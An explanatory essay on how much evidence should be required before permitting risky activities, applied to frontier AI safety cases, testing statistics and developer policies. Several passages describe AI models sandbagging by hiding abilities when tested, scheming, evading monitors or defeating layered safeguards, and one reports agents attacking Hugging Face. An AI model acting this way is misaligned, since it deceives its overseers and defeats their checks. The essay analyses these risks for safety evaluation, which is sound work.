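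Caution can have irreversible costs too. The OECD gives the example of global warming, where money spent on controlling emissions may be unrecoverable, but the warming that occurs while governments wait for better science may be irreversible. The prospect of learning more is therefore a reason to keep options open, which may mean restricting an activity now or delaying an expensive restriction. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000) examine when it is best to start preventing a risk before better information about its size arrives.

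There is little evidence on how large quasi-option value is. A study of Costa Rican forests, reviewed by the OECD, found that quasi-option value justified more conservation but mattered considerably less than ordinary questions of valuation, such as how to count benefits to the rest of the world. In a survey of 158 people about cleaning up a lake in Iowa, however, the cost of committing before learning more was over 75% of what they would pay on average for the improvement.

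### When refusal also costs lives

A catastrophic harm does not always call for a strict standard, because the benefit may be similarly large. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, considers whether to launch AI that far surpasses human abilities. He assumes people now have an average of 40 years left to live, and that a successful launch would raise this to 1,400 years by curing ageing. Launching immediately then increases life expectancy as long as the probability that it kills everyone is below 97%. The b/h rule gives the same figure, since the benefit is 1,360 years and the harm is 1,400. If success added only 20 years, the limit would be 20/60, or 33%.

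Bostrom's calculation counts only people alive today. He notes that if future generations are included, even very long delays can be best, provided they reduce the risk of extinction. Averaging life expectancy also treats a 96% chance that everyone dies as equivalent to the certain death of 96% of people, with the survivors living for 1,400 years. Many people who might accept the gamble for themselves would refuse to impose those certain deaths on others. Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead*, calls Bostrom's position abhorrent in present circumstances.

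If the launch can be delayed, the 97% limit no longer determines when it should happen. In a 2021 model that Bostrom summarises, the best time to launch is when the yearly proportional improvement in the chance of success has fallen to the yearly background risk of death. That risk is about 2.5% for someone with 40 years left to live. Suppose the launch risk is now 20%. If research halves it every year, the chance of success rises from 80% to 90%, 95% and then 97.5%, and waiting three years is worthwhile. If research removes 90% of the risk each year, waiting one year is enough. If it removes only 5%, the chance of success rises from 80% to 81% in the first year, which is too little to justify waiting.

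In most of Bostrom's scenarios, the best delay is less than ten years, unless the initial risk is very high and safety research is slow. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a non-profit research group, to delay superintelligence until 2040. Even this longer delay would give up only the benefits superintelligence would otherwise have provided before 2040, whereas a ban would give up everything it might ever provide.

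Bostrom also models safety tests that a system fails with a probability equal to its actual risk. Each pass is weak evidence that the risk is low. A system with a 10% risk passes 90% of the time and one with a 20% risk passes 80% of the time, so a pass is only 1.125 times as probable for the safer system. If the risks stayed the same, it would take 20 passes in a row before the results were 10 times as probable for the safer system. Tests still improve the outcome in his model because the decision-maker launches sooner after repeated passes and later after failures. They would be useless to someone who planned to launch on a fixed date whatever the results.

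The person who wants to launch may also have a different threshold from everyone else. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, which concerns AI with general human-level abilities or beyond, finds that a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity. It also finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept more risk than that. The same is true of any applicant who would receive most of the benefit and bear little of the harm, which is a reason to leave the decision to someone else.

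### Losses with no clear upper bound

The b/h rule requires a figure for h, but for some risks nobody can estimate it. Suppose an activity has a 1 in 5,000 chance of causing a loss of 1,000b, a 1 in 50,000 chance of causing a loss of 10,000b, and so on, with each loss ten times as large and a tenth as likely as the one before. Each possible loss adds 0.2b to the expected harm. If the largest possible loss is a million times b, the total is 0.8b and the authority should permit the activity. If it is a trillion times b, the total is 2b and the authority should refuse. If there is no upper limit, the expected harm is infinite and no benefit would be large enough to justify the activity.

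The American economist Martin Weitzman made an argument of this kind about climate change in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). When existing knowledge does not limit the possible damage narrowly enough, the probability of extreme losses falls slowly as the losses grow, which statisticians call a fat tail. Under certain conditions, the expected loss is then indefinitely large, a result known as the Dismal Theorem. Because people cannot lose more than everything they have, the theorem also assumes that the value of each remaining unit of consumption to their welfare grows without limit as consumption approaches zero.

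Nordhaus (2009), in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem*, replied that these conditions do not hold for a wide range of uncertain scenarios, though he agreed that the choice of probability distribution is important. In the numerical example, if each tenfold increase in the loss made it a hundred times less likely rather than ten times, the expected harm would be about 0.22b however large the worst loss could be, and the authority should permit the activity. Experience gives little evidence about which assumption is right, because the largest losses have never happened.

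Even where its conditions hold, the theorem does not automatically favour refusal. Refusing a technology might also leave people exposed to a catastrophe that the technology could have prevented, as Bostrom argues about advanced AI. If both choices have an infinite expected loss, comparing their expected losses does not show which is better.

Evidence that limits the size of the harm can be as useful as evidence that harm is unlikely. If a containment building reduces the harm from a faulty reactor from 1,000b to 20b, the required probability of safety falls from 99.9% to 95%. If the prior probability that the reactor is faulty is 10%, the applicant needs evidence of safety with a likelihood ratio of 2.1 instead of 111.

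### Harm that others would cause anyway

An applicant may argue that refusal is pointless because a competitor will do the same thing. This affects the calculation because, as Kaplow notes, harm and benefit are both differences between what happens with permission and without it. Suppose a harmful activity would cause harm of 1,000b, and a competitor is 90% likely to go ahead with it if the authority refuses the applicant. Refusal then prevents only 100b of expected harm. If refusal still forfeits the full benefit b, the authority should refuse only when the probability that the activity is harmful is above 1%, rather than 0.1%.

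But the competitor would usually provide the benefit too. If it would serve customers just as well, refusal gives up only 0.1b, and the limit is again 0.1%. The argument therefore raises the limit only when competitors would replace more of the harm than of the benefit. A government might conclude that they would if the harm would spread worldwide but it counted only the benefits to its own citizens.

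The argument is stronger when the competitor is less careful than the applicant. Suppose the probability of harm is 1% for the applicant's activity and 3% for the competitor's, and that the competitor has a 50% probability of going ahead, but only if the authority refuses the applicant. The expected value of permission is b − 10b = −9b, and that of refusal is 0.5 × (b − 30b) = −14.5b. Permission is therefore less harmful, even though the applicant's probability of harm is ten times the usual limit. But if the competitor might go ahead in either case, permission only adds the applicant's risk to the competitor's.

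Every applicant in a field can argue that refusing it a license would do little good because others will go ahead anyway. An authority with licensing power over the whole field can answer by applying the same rule to every applicant, since refusing them all prevents the whole harm. A national authority facing foreign competitors cannot do this unless their governments agree to a similar rule. Without that agreement, it has to judge how competitors will respond as well as whether the activity is safe, and applicants have an interest in exaggerating how likely others are to go ahead.

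Weak enforcement has a similar effect, because people who ignore a ban still cause the harm. Kaplow points out that an electricity company can hardly run an unlicensed nuclear plant in secret, whereas some prohibited drugs are widely sold despite costly enforcement.

### When the standard affects investment

Many permission decisions also influence what people do beforehand. A pharmaceutical company spends years developing a drug before it applies for approval, and a student trains for years before applying for a medical licence. Other decisions, such as taking away a drunk driver's licence, both punish past conduct and prevent future harm. Kaplow recommends adding the effects on earlier behaviour to the effects on future conduct. A stricter standard for approving drugs blocks more harmful drugs and discourages companies from developing them, but it also does the same to safe drugs.

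Suppose a slightly stricter standard would block two more harmful drugs, for a gain of 30 each, and ten more safe drugs, for a loss of 5 each. For drugs that already exist, the net gain is 60 − 50 = 10. But companies expecting more refusals also abandon eight safe drugs that the authority would have approved. Each would have earned a profit of 2, just enough to cover its development, and given patients 3 more in benefits than they paid for it. The companies lose almost nothing by abandoning these drugs, but patients lose 24, so the stricter standard does more harm than good. It could still be beneficial overall if companies also abandoned harmful drugs that the authority would have approved by mistake.

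Where the harm is 1,000 times the benefit, losing safe projects matters much less, because preventing one harmful activity is worth as much as 999 safe ones. The standard's effect on investment in safety can matter more. A standard that applicants can meet with effort gives them a reason to develop better designs, which lower the prior probability of harm, and better tests, which strengthen the evidence. If no affordable amount of research could meet the standard, companies have no reason to pay for it to win approval, and the authority may never learn which designs were safe.

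## The bar for AI safety claims, 2023 to 2026

By 2023, outside evaluators had begun testing some of the most advanced AI models for dangerous abilities before release. Contributors to an online forum on AI risk disagreed about what should follow when the evaluators found no such abilities. Under one norm, the company that developed the model could then release it. Critics wanted the company to show that the model was safe, as a drug company must before selling a medicine. They proposed proof beyond a reasonable doubt, with a government body reviewing the evidence.

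The proposal would make developers produce the evidence, make them lose if the reviewers remained undecided, and set a high threshold of proof. The burden of production is the easiest part to defend. Developers know how they trained the model and can usually test it more cheaply than outsiders can, and on Hay and Spier's analysis that burden should depend on cost. The analogy with criminal trials is a weaker guide to the threshold. If a catastrophe would be 1,000 times as bad as losing the model's benefits, the b/h rule requires a 99.9% probability of safety, so the criminal standard of roughly 95% would be too lenient, although it would be too strict for a harm only four times the benefit.

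### Maximum risks and safety cases

*Affirmative safety* (2024) replaces the phrase "reasonable doubt" with numbers. Regulators would name categories of risk and set a maximum probability for each, and developers would have to show that they stayed below it. The paper's illustrative limits include 1 in 100,000 for a major security risk from AI-enabled biological weapons, 1 in 100,000 for a widespread loss of human control over AI, and 1 in 1,000 for an unexpected economic shock from automation.

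Nuclear regulation provides a precedent, since a reactor's designers must show that they expect less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year of operation. A limit of 1 in 100,000 for AI would need a similar unit. If it applied to each model and companies released 50 models a year, the total risk could reach 1 in 2,000 a year.

The limit also applies to the probability of a disaster, which is lower than the probability that the model is unsafe. If an unsafe model had a 1% chance of causing the disaster, a developer could meet the limit of 1 in 100,000 by showing that the model was at most 0.1% likely to be unsafe.

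A developer could present its evidence as a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear regulation introduced safety cases in 1965, and other industries later adopted them. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) proposed them for the most capable AI systems. In that paper, "safe enough" means that the system poses no unacceptable risk, so someone still has to decide which risks are acceptable.

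### Does the demand amount to a ban?

In the 2023 debate, opponents replied that nobody knew how to prove an AI system safe, so a literal demand for proof would ban AI development. They expected a looser reading to work badly too, because officials might accept a proof thousands of pages long, which only companies with compliance departments could write, or settle for something easy to check but barely related to safety, such as proof that a model never produces a racial slur. Another contributor worried that strict rules would hold back a responsible developer and let a less careful one go first.

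A safety standard stated as a probability can be met without certainty, which would require evidence with an infinite likelihood ratio that no test can supply. If a model starts with a 10% probability of being unsafe, evidence with a likelihood ratio of 111 is enough to reach a 99.9% probability of safety. A model so limited that its probability of being unsafe is already below 0.1% would need no further evidence.

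This reply works only if developers can obtain evidence of the required strength. If the best available tests give a ratio of 20, a model that starts at 10% cannot reach 99.9%, and the rule bans it until someone devises a better test. The opponents would be right about the effect on that model, though not about AI development as a whole.

Difficulty of proof is still not a reason to lower the standard of proof. As with the psychiatric evidence in *Addington*, it matters only because of the losses a refusal would cause, which are already included in the b/h rule.

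### How many clean tests?

Suppose a developer wants to show that its model does something dangerous in fewer than 1 in 1,000 uses. If the true rate were exactly 1 in 1,000, the chance of seeing no failure in N independent trials would be 0.999 to the power N. That chance falls to 5% after about 3,000 trials. A developer with 3,000 clean trials can therefore exclude a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 or more with 95% confidence. In general, the number of clean trials needed is about

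ln(1/α) / (failure rate to be excluded),

where α is the accepted chance of error, here 0.05.

| Failure rate to be excluded | Clean trials for 95% confidence | Clean trials for 99.9% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 690 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 6,900 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 300,000 | 690,000 |

Whether a failure rate of 1 in 1,000 is low enough depends on how often people use the model and how much harm a failure causes. At a million uses a day, that rate allows 1,000 failures a day. The trials must also resemble real use, and thousands of repeats of the same few questions would not be independent trials.

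A 95% confidence level means that a model with the excluded failure rate would pass the whole series of trials with a probability of at most 5%. It does not mean that the model is 95% likely to be safe. If r is the probability that an unsafe model passes the series, a pass has a likelihood ratio of at most 1/r in favour of safety, reached only if safe models always pass. With r at 5%, the ratio is at most 20, which lowers a 10% probability of harm to 0.55%. Lowering it to 0.1% requires a ratio of 111, so r must be below about 0.9%. For a model that fails once in 1,000 uses, that takes about 4,700 trials without a failure.

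Adding trials eventually stops helping if some unsafe models would pass them all, like the reactor designs whose flaw no test could detect. A model might, for example, recognise that it is being tested and hide what it can do, which researchers call sandbagging. If 2% of unsafe models would pass every trial this way, even a million clean trials would only reduce a 10% probability of harm to about 0.22%.

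*Affirmative safety* suggests a way to find out how often deception would succeed. Someone trains a set of models, some deceptive and some not, that behave identically on the chosen inputs. The developer then has to pick out the deceptive ones by examining their internal workings. To show with 95% confidence that its method misses fewer than 0.9% of deceptive models, the developer would have to catch about 330 without missing any. Even then, a model that became deceptive by accident might differ from those trained to be deceptive.

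### Failures nobody has seen yet

To count clean trials, a developer must know which failures to look for. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates the chance that the next use will reveal a new kind of failure. The statistician I. J. Good published a classic estimate of this chance in 1953, which divides the number of kinds seen exactly once by the number of trials. If 1,000 trials reveal 12 kinds of failure once each, the chance that the next trial reveals a new kind is about 1.2%.

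A developer who recalculates this after every trial and stops as soon as the figure looks low enough may have stopped when it was low by chance. Li and colleagues construct an upper limit that, with a chosen probability, holds throughout testing, so the developer can stop whenever the limit falls below its target. On records of real sessions with AI coding agents, their limit was tighter than a standard one that is valid only when the developer fixes the number of trials in advance.

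The basic guarantee assumes that the test tasks are independent and come from the same mix as real tasks. Li and colleagues extend it to a different mix of tasks and to imperfect automatic labelling of failures. Even the extended guarantee would not cover a model that behaves differently once testing ends. It also limits only the frequency of new failures, not their severity, so the next one could be anything from a deleted file to a catastrophe.

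### What a clean record means for a long task

Many dangerous tasks have several steps, and a model may complete none of the steps in testing. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) reanalyses a 2024 evaluation in which two of Google's Gemini models attempted a four-step task. The evaluators started each model from a prepared position at each step and ran it ten times without help. Each model failed all 40 of its runs.

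A model with an 8.8% chance of success at every step would still produce such a record 2.5% of the time. At that rate, it would pass all four steps in a row about once in 16,600 tries. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues then calculate how many attempts at single steps the model could make in the real world before its chance of finishing the task might exceed 1%. They get 185 attempts if every failure sends the model back to the beginning, but only 10 if it keeps the steps it has already passed.

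Both figures assume that the chance of success at each step never exceeds the one in the tests, whatever happened before. This fails if the attempts share a hidden cause. Suppose 8.8% of users know a trick that makes the model succeed at every step. In tests with randomly chosen users, each step would still succeed 8.8% of the time, but the model's chance of finishing the whole task in four attempts would be 8.8% instead of 0.006%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues stress that the tests do not check the assumption about each step, so a decision-maker who relies on the record needs separate evidence for it.

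### Confidence in a whole argument

A safety case combines test results with many assumptions about how people will use, monitor and protect the system. Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, asked how much confidence such a case can support. They used Assurance 2.0, a safety engineering method in which users first build an argument where every conclusion follows from stated premises. Users then search for doubts, called defeaters, and decide whether any that remain are tolerable. They assign probabilities only after completing these steps.

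Barrett and colleagues applied the method to part of a template for showing that a model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. There, the developer claims it could respond to a new kind of AI-enabled attack within seven days. It would detect the attack within one day, revise the safety case within five, and take the model offline within one more. Each of these three claims depends on two premises, some evidence and an assumption linking that evidence to the claim. A seventh premise is that the three steps follow each other without delay.

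Multiplying illustrative probabilities for the seven parts gave an overall confidence of about 20%. A more cautious method, which adds up the doubts about each part, gave zero. Each part would need a probability of about 99.3% for the overall confidence to reach 95%. A full safety case is much larger. If it needed ten such fragments, each independent and 95% certain, the probability that all of them held would be only 60%.

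A system can be safe even if the argument for its safety fails. Suppose there is a 5% chance that some premise is false, and a 2% chance that the system is harmful if so. The probability of harm is then 0.05 × 0.02, or 0.1%, provided the system is safe whenever all the premises hold. The b/h rule applies to this figure, not to the 95% confidence in the argument. The developer would still have to justify the 2%, which is a prior for systems whose safety case has failed.

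Multiplying confidence levels also puts thorough developers at a disadvantage, because each assumption they state lowers the overall confidence. Separate arguments for the same conclusion can raise it. Two independent arguments, each 95% certain and each sufficient alone, would leave only 0.25% doubt. But a shared weakness, such as reliance on the same tests, would remove much of this gain.

Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, who developed Assurance 2.0, say that its absolute figures mean little and recommend using them to compare arguments. In a study that Barrett and colleagues cite, 13 of 19 practitioners had a negative view of quantitative methods and only one had a positive view. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking several language models to estimate the probabilities and revise them in rounds, as panels of human experts sometimes do. This would make the estimates easier to reproduce,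 but models trained on similar data could converge on the same wrong estimates.

### An outside review of a real case

Google DeepMind published a safety case arguing that its Gemini 2.5 Pro model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developer did not intend. The company argued that a scheming model would need to act as stealthily as the most skilled humans and understand its own situation, and it used tests to argue that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not have both abilities.

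*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review that took about four person-months. The reviewers thought the test results moderately confirmed that the model performed poorly on the chosen tasks, but only weakly confirmed the claim that mattered, that it lacked the dangerous abilities in actual use. They also found no proof that the model had not been sandbagging.

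The reviewers considered expressing this judgement as likelihood ratios but decided against it because the numbers would have been highly subjective, the tests overlapped, and the main disagreement was about whether the tests measured the right thing. The company had given no figure for its own confidence, and the reviewers did not calculate one because they thought the argument had to be sound before a figure would be useful. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reaches a similar point with an example case, for a firm called RobotCorp, that is still too immature to yield a confidence figure.

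The review also challenged the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In 2024, a faulty software update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million computers, though no one had hidden anything. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after a mistaken software release, but this is a weaker example because the reviewers set the financial threshold for severe harm at $1 billion. The CrowdStrike crash still shows that a single change can do enormous damage under ordinary oversight. A very low r on tests of stealth would not protect against that kind of accident.

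### Evidence from how developers build the system

Safety engineers object that AI developers use the term "safety case" but follow little of the practice. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, complain that AI safety cases mostly justify releasing a system after the company has finished building it. They argue that an aircraft is safe to fly because engineers reduced its dangers throughout its design, not merely because it did not crash in tests. They want a safety case to begin with development and continue until the system goes out of use.

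Evidence about how a model was developed can lower the prior probability that it is unsafe. If careful development reduced that prior from 10% to 1%, developers could bring the probability down to 0.1% with an r of up to 9.9% instead of 0.9%. Aircraft makers can point to decades of experience linking their methods to low accident rates. AI developers have much less evidence that any training method produces safe models, so they cannot simply assume the lower prior.

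Feakins and colleagues point to a British principle for risks that developers cannot remove, including catastrophes too severe for an ordinary expected-loss calculation. The principle is that risk should be "as low as reasonably practicable", which means developers must keep reducing it until the cost of doing more would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement.

For example, a safeguard that lowers the chance of a $10 billion loss from 0.2% to 0.1% saves $10 million on average. The principle might require it even if it cost $15 million, whereas an ordinary cost-benefit comparison would not. However, the principle alone does not determine when to abandon a project. If every affordable safeguard still left a 5% chance of a catastrophe 1,000 times as bad as the benefit, the b/h rule would forbid the release.

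### A biology trial that settles neither claim

The choice of burden and threshold can decide the outcome even when everyone accepts the same data. In February 2026, researchers reported a trial in which 153 novices attempted biology laboratory work, some with help from mid-2025 AI models and some without. The success rate was 5.2% with AI and 6.6% without it. If the groups were about equal in size, four people succeeded with AI and five without.

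A post-hoc analysis, designed after the results were in, estimated that AI multiplied novices' success at a typical task by 1.4. The 95% interval ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI reducing their success or more than doubling it. Treating the uncertainty as a bell curve on a logarithmic scale gives these rough probabilities.

| Claim | Probability | Proved at 50%? | Proved at 95%? |
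|---|---|---|---|
| AI increased success | 85% | Yes | No |
| AI did not increase success | 15% | No | No |
| AI at least doubled success | 13% | No | No |
| AI did not double success | 87% | Yes | No |

At a 95% standard, a regulator who had to prove that AI helps novices would fail, and so would a developer who had to prove that it does not. Under preponderance, the regulator could establish that AI helped novices, and the developer could establish that it did not double their success rate. The probabilities deserve little weight, because the analysis was post hoc and the trial's main comparison depended on about nine successes.

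A larger trial would help. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in success from 6.6% to 13.2%, researchers would need about 320 people in each group. Developers would probably release more capable models before the trial finished, and the results might not apply to those models.

### The bars developers set for themselves

AI companies already have to make such decisions. OpenAI has sometimes placed a model in a higher danger category as a precaution, because it "cannot rule out" that the model has reached a capability threshold. Anthropic's 2026 system cards, the reports that accompany its models, include findings on whether a model has crossed the company's own thresholds. These two kinds of statement can lead to different decisions on the same evidence. Suppose the threshold were a doubling of novices' success, and the probability that a model had crossed it were the 13% in the table.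 A company that had to rule out a crossing with 95% confidence would treat the model as dangerous, while one that asked whether the model had probably crossed the threshold would not.

A precautionary classification makes sense when its main consequence is additional safeguards rather than a ban. If unnecessary safeguards do 1 unit of harm and failing to apply necessary ones does 50, then under Kaplan's formula, applying them is justified whenever the probability of danger is above 1/51, or about 2%. The harm from unnecessary safeguards includes refusing help to legitimate researchers, which is a form of chilling. "Cannot rule out" also needs a probability threshold. Without one, it would cover every model, since no test reduces the probability of danger to zero.

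Google DeepMind instead leaves a margin by setting alert thresholds below its critical capability levels. If a model stays under the alert threshold, the company assumes that neither that model nor any other developed before the next regular test has reached the critical level. The margin is large enough only if abilities do not grow too quickly between tests. The outside reviewers noted that the safety case relies on models lacking certain abilities, some of which developers are trying to improve.

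Companies also differ in what they promise to do when safeguards fall short. An early edition of *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, by the AI evaluation organisation METR, covered three companies' policies, all of which set conditions for halting development and deployment if the company could not manage the risks adequately. What these promises require depends on what each company counts as adequate.

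By September 2026, OpenAI wanted evidence of safety before training as well as before release. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which it published that month, calls for structured safety documentation before a company continues any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. OpenAI described full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" because models behave in unexpected ways at each new level of ability, which makes the rigour of aviation or nuclear power hard to match.

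OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) describes a safety review that a model must pass before moving from research to internal use and then to public release. OpenAI said it had held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet its safety standards. The company now relies on several layers of protection, after an attack by its own agents on the AI platform Hugging Face in July showed that isolating a model during training was not enough. Reviewers ask whether the combined protections are sufficient for the model's abilities and access.

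The chance that every layer of safeguards fails at once is hard to estimate. If four layers each failed 10% of the time, independently, all four would fail together once in 10,000 times. But if a capable model had a 1 in 200 chance of finding one weakness that defeated them all, the chance of complete failure would be at least 50 times as high. Testing each layer separately would not reveal this higher risk.

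### Who decides what is enough?

Outside checks can correct a developer's bias towards approving its own product. In September 2026, California's governor signed SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a framework for independent evaluation and audits of AI systems, according to The Business Times' *OpenAI pushes for mandatory national AI safety rules*. OpenAI backed both laws and asked Congress for national rules on testing, independent assessment and incident reporting.

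OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* applies the same process to "catastrophic" risks under California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act and "systemic" risks under the European Union's AI Act. When OpenAI (2026) announced the framework in May, it said some of its internal practices went beyond current legal requirements.

An audit requirement determines who examines the evidence but not, by itself, how strong the evidence must be. Two honest auditors might agree that a model has a 0.5% chance of causing a catastrophe. One who accepts risks of up to 1% would approve it, and one with a limit of 0.1% would not. If the law lets auditors set the limit, developers have a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

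OpenAI has since proposed shared rules for all leading developers. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), an AI-assisted news summary from December, developers would have to show that their safeguards were adequate before crossing each in a series of capability thresholds. The first check would concern how well people can monitor a model. The proposal does not specify the threshold or what a developer would have to do to pass.

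Monitoring is a sensible place to start, because it affects how strongly a clean record supports a claim of safety. If monitors would miss an unsafe model's misbehaviour 5% of the time, a clean record has a likelihood ratio of at most 20. If they would miss it 0.5% of the time, the ratio could be as high as 200, which would reduce a 10% probability of harm to less than 0.1%.
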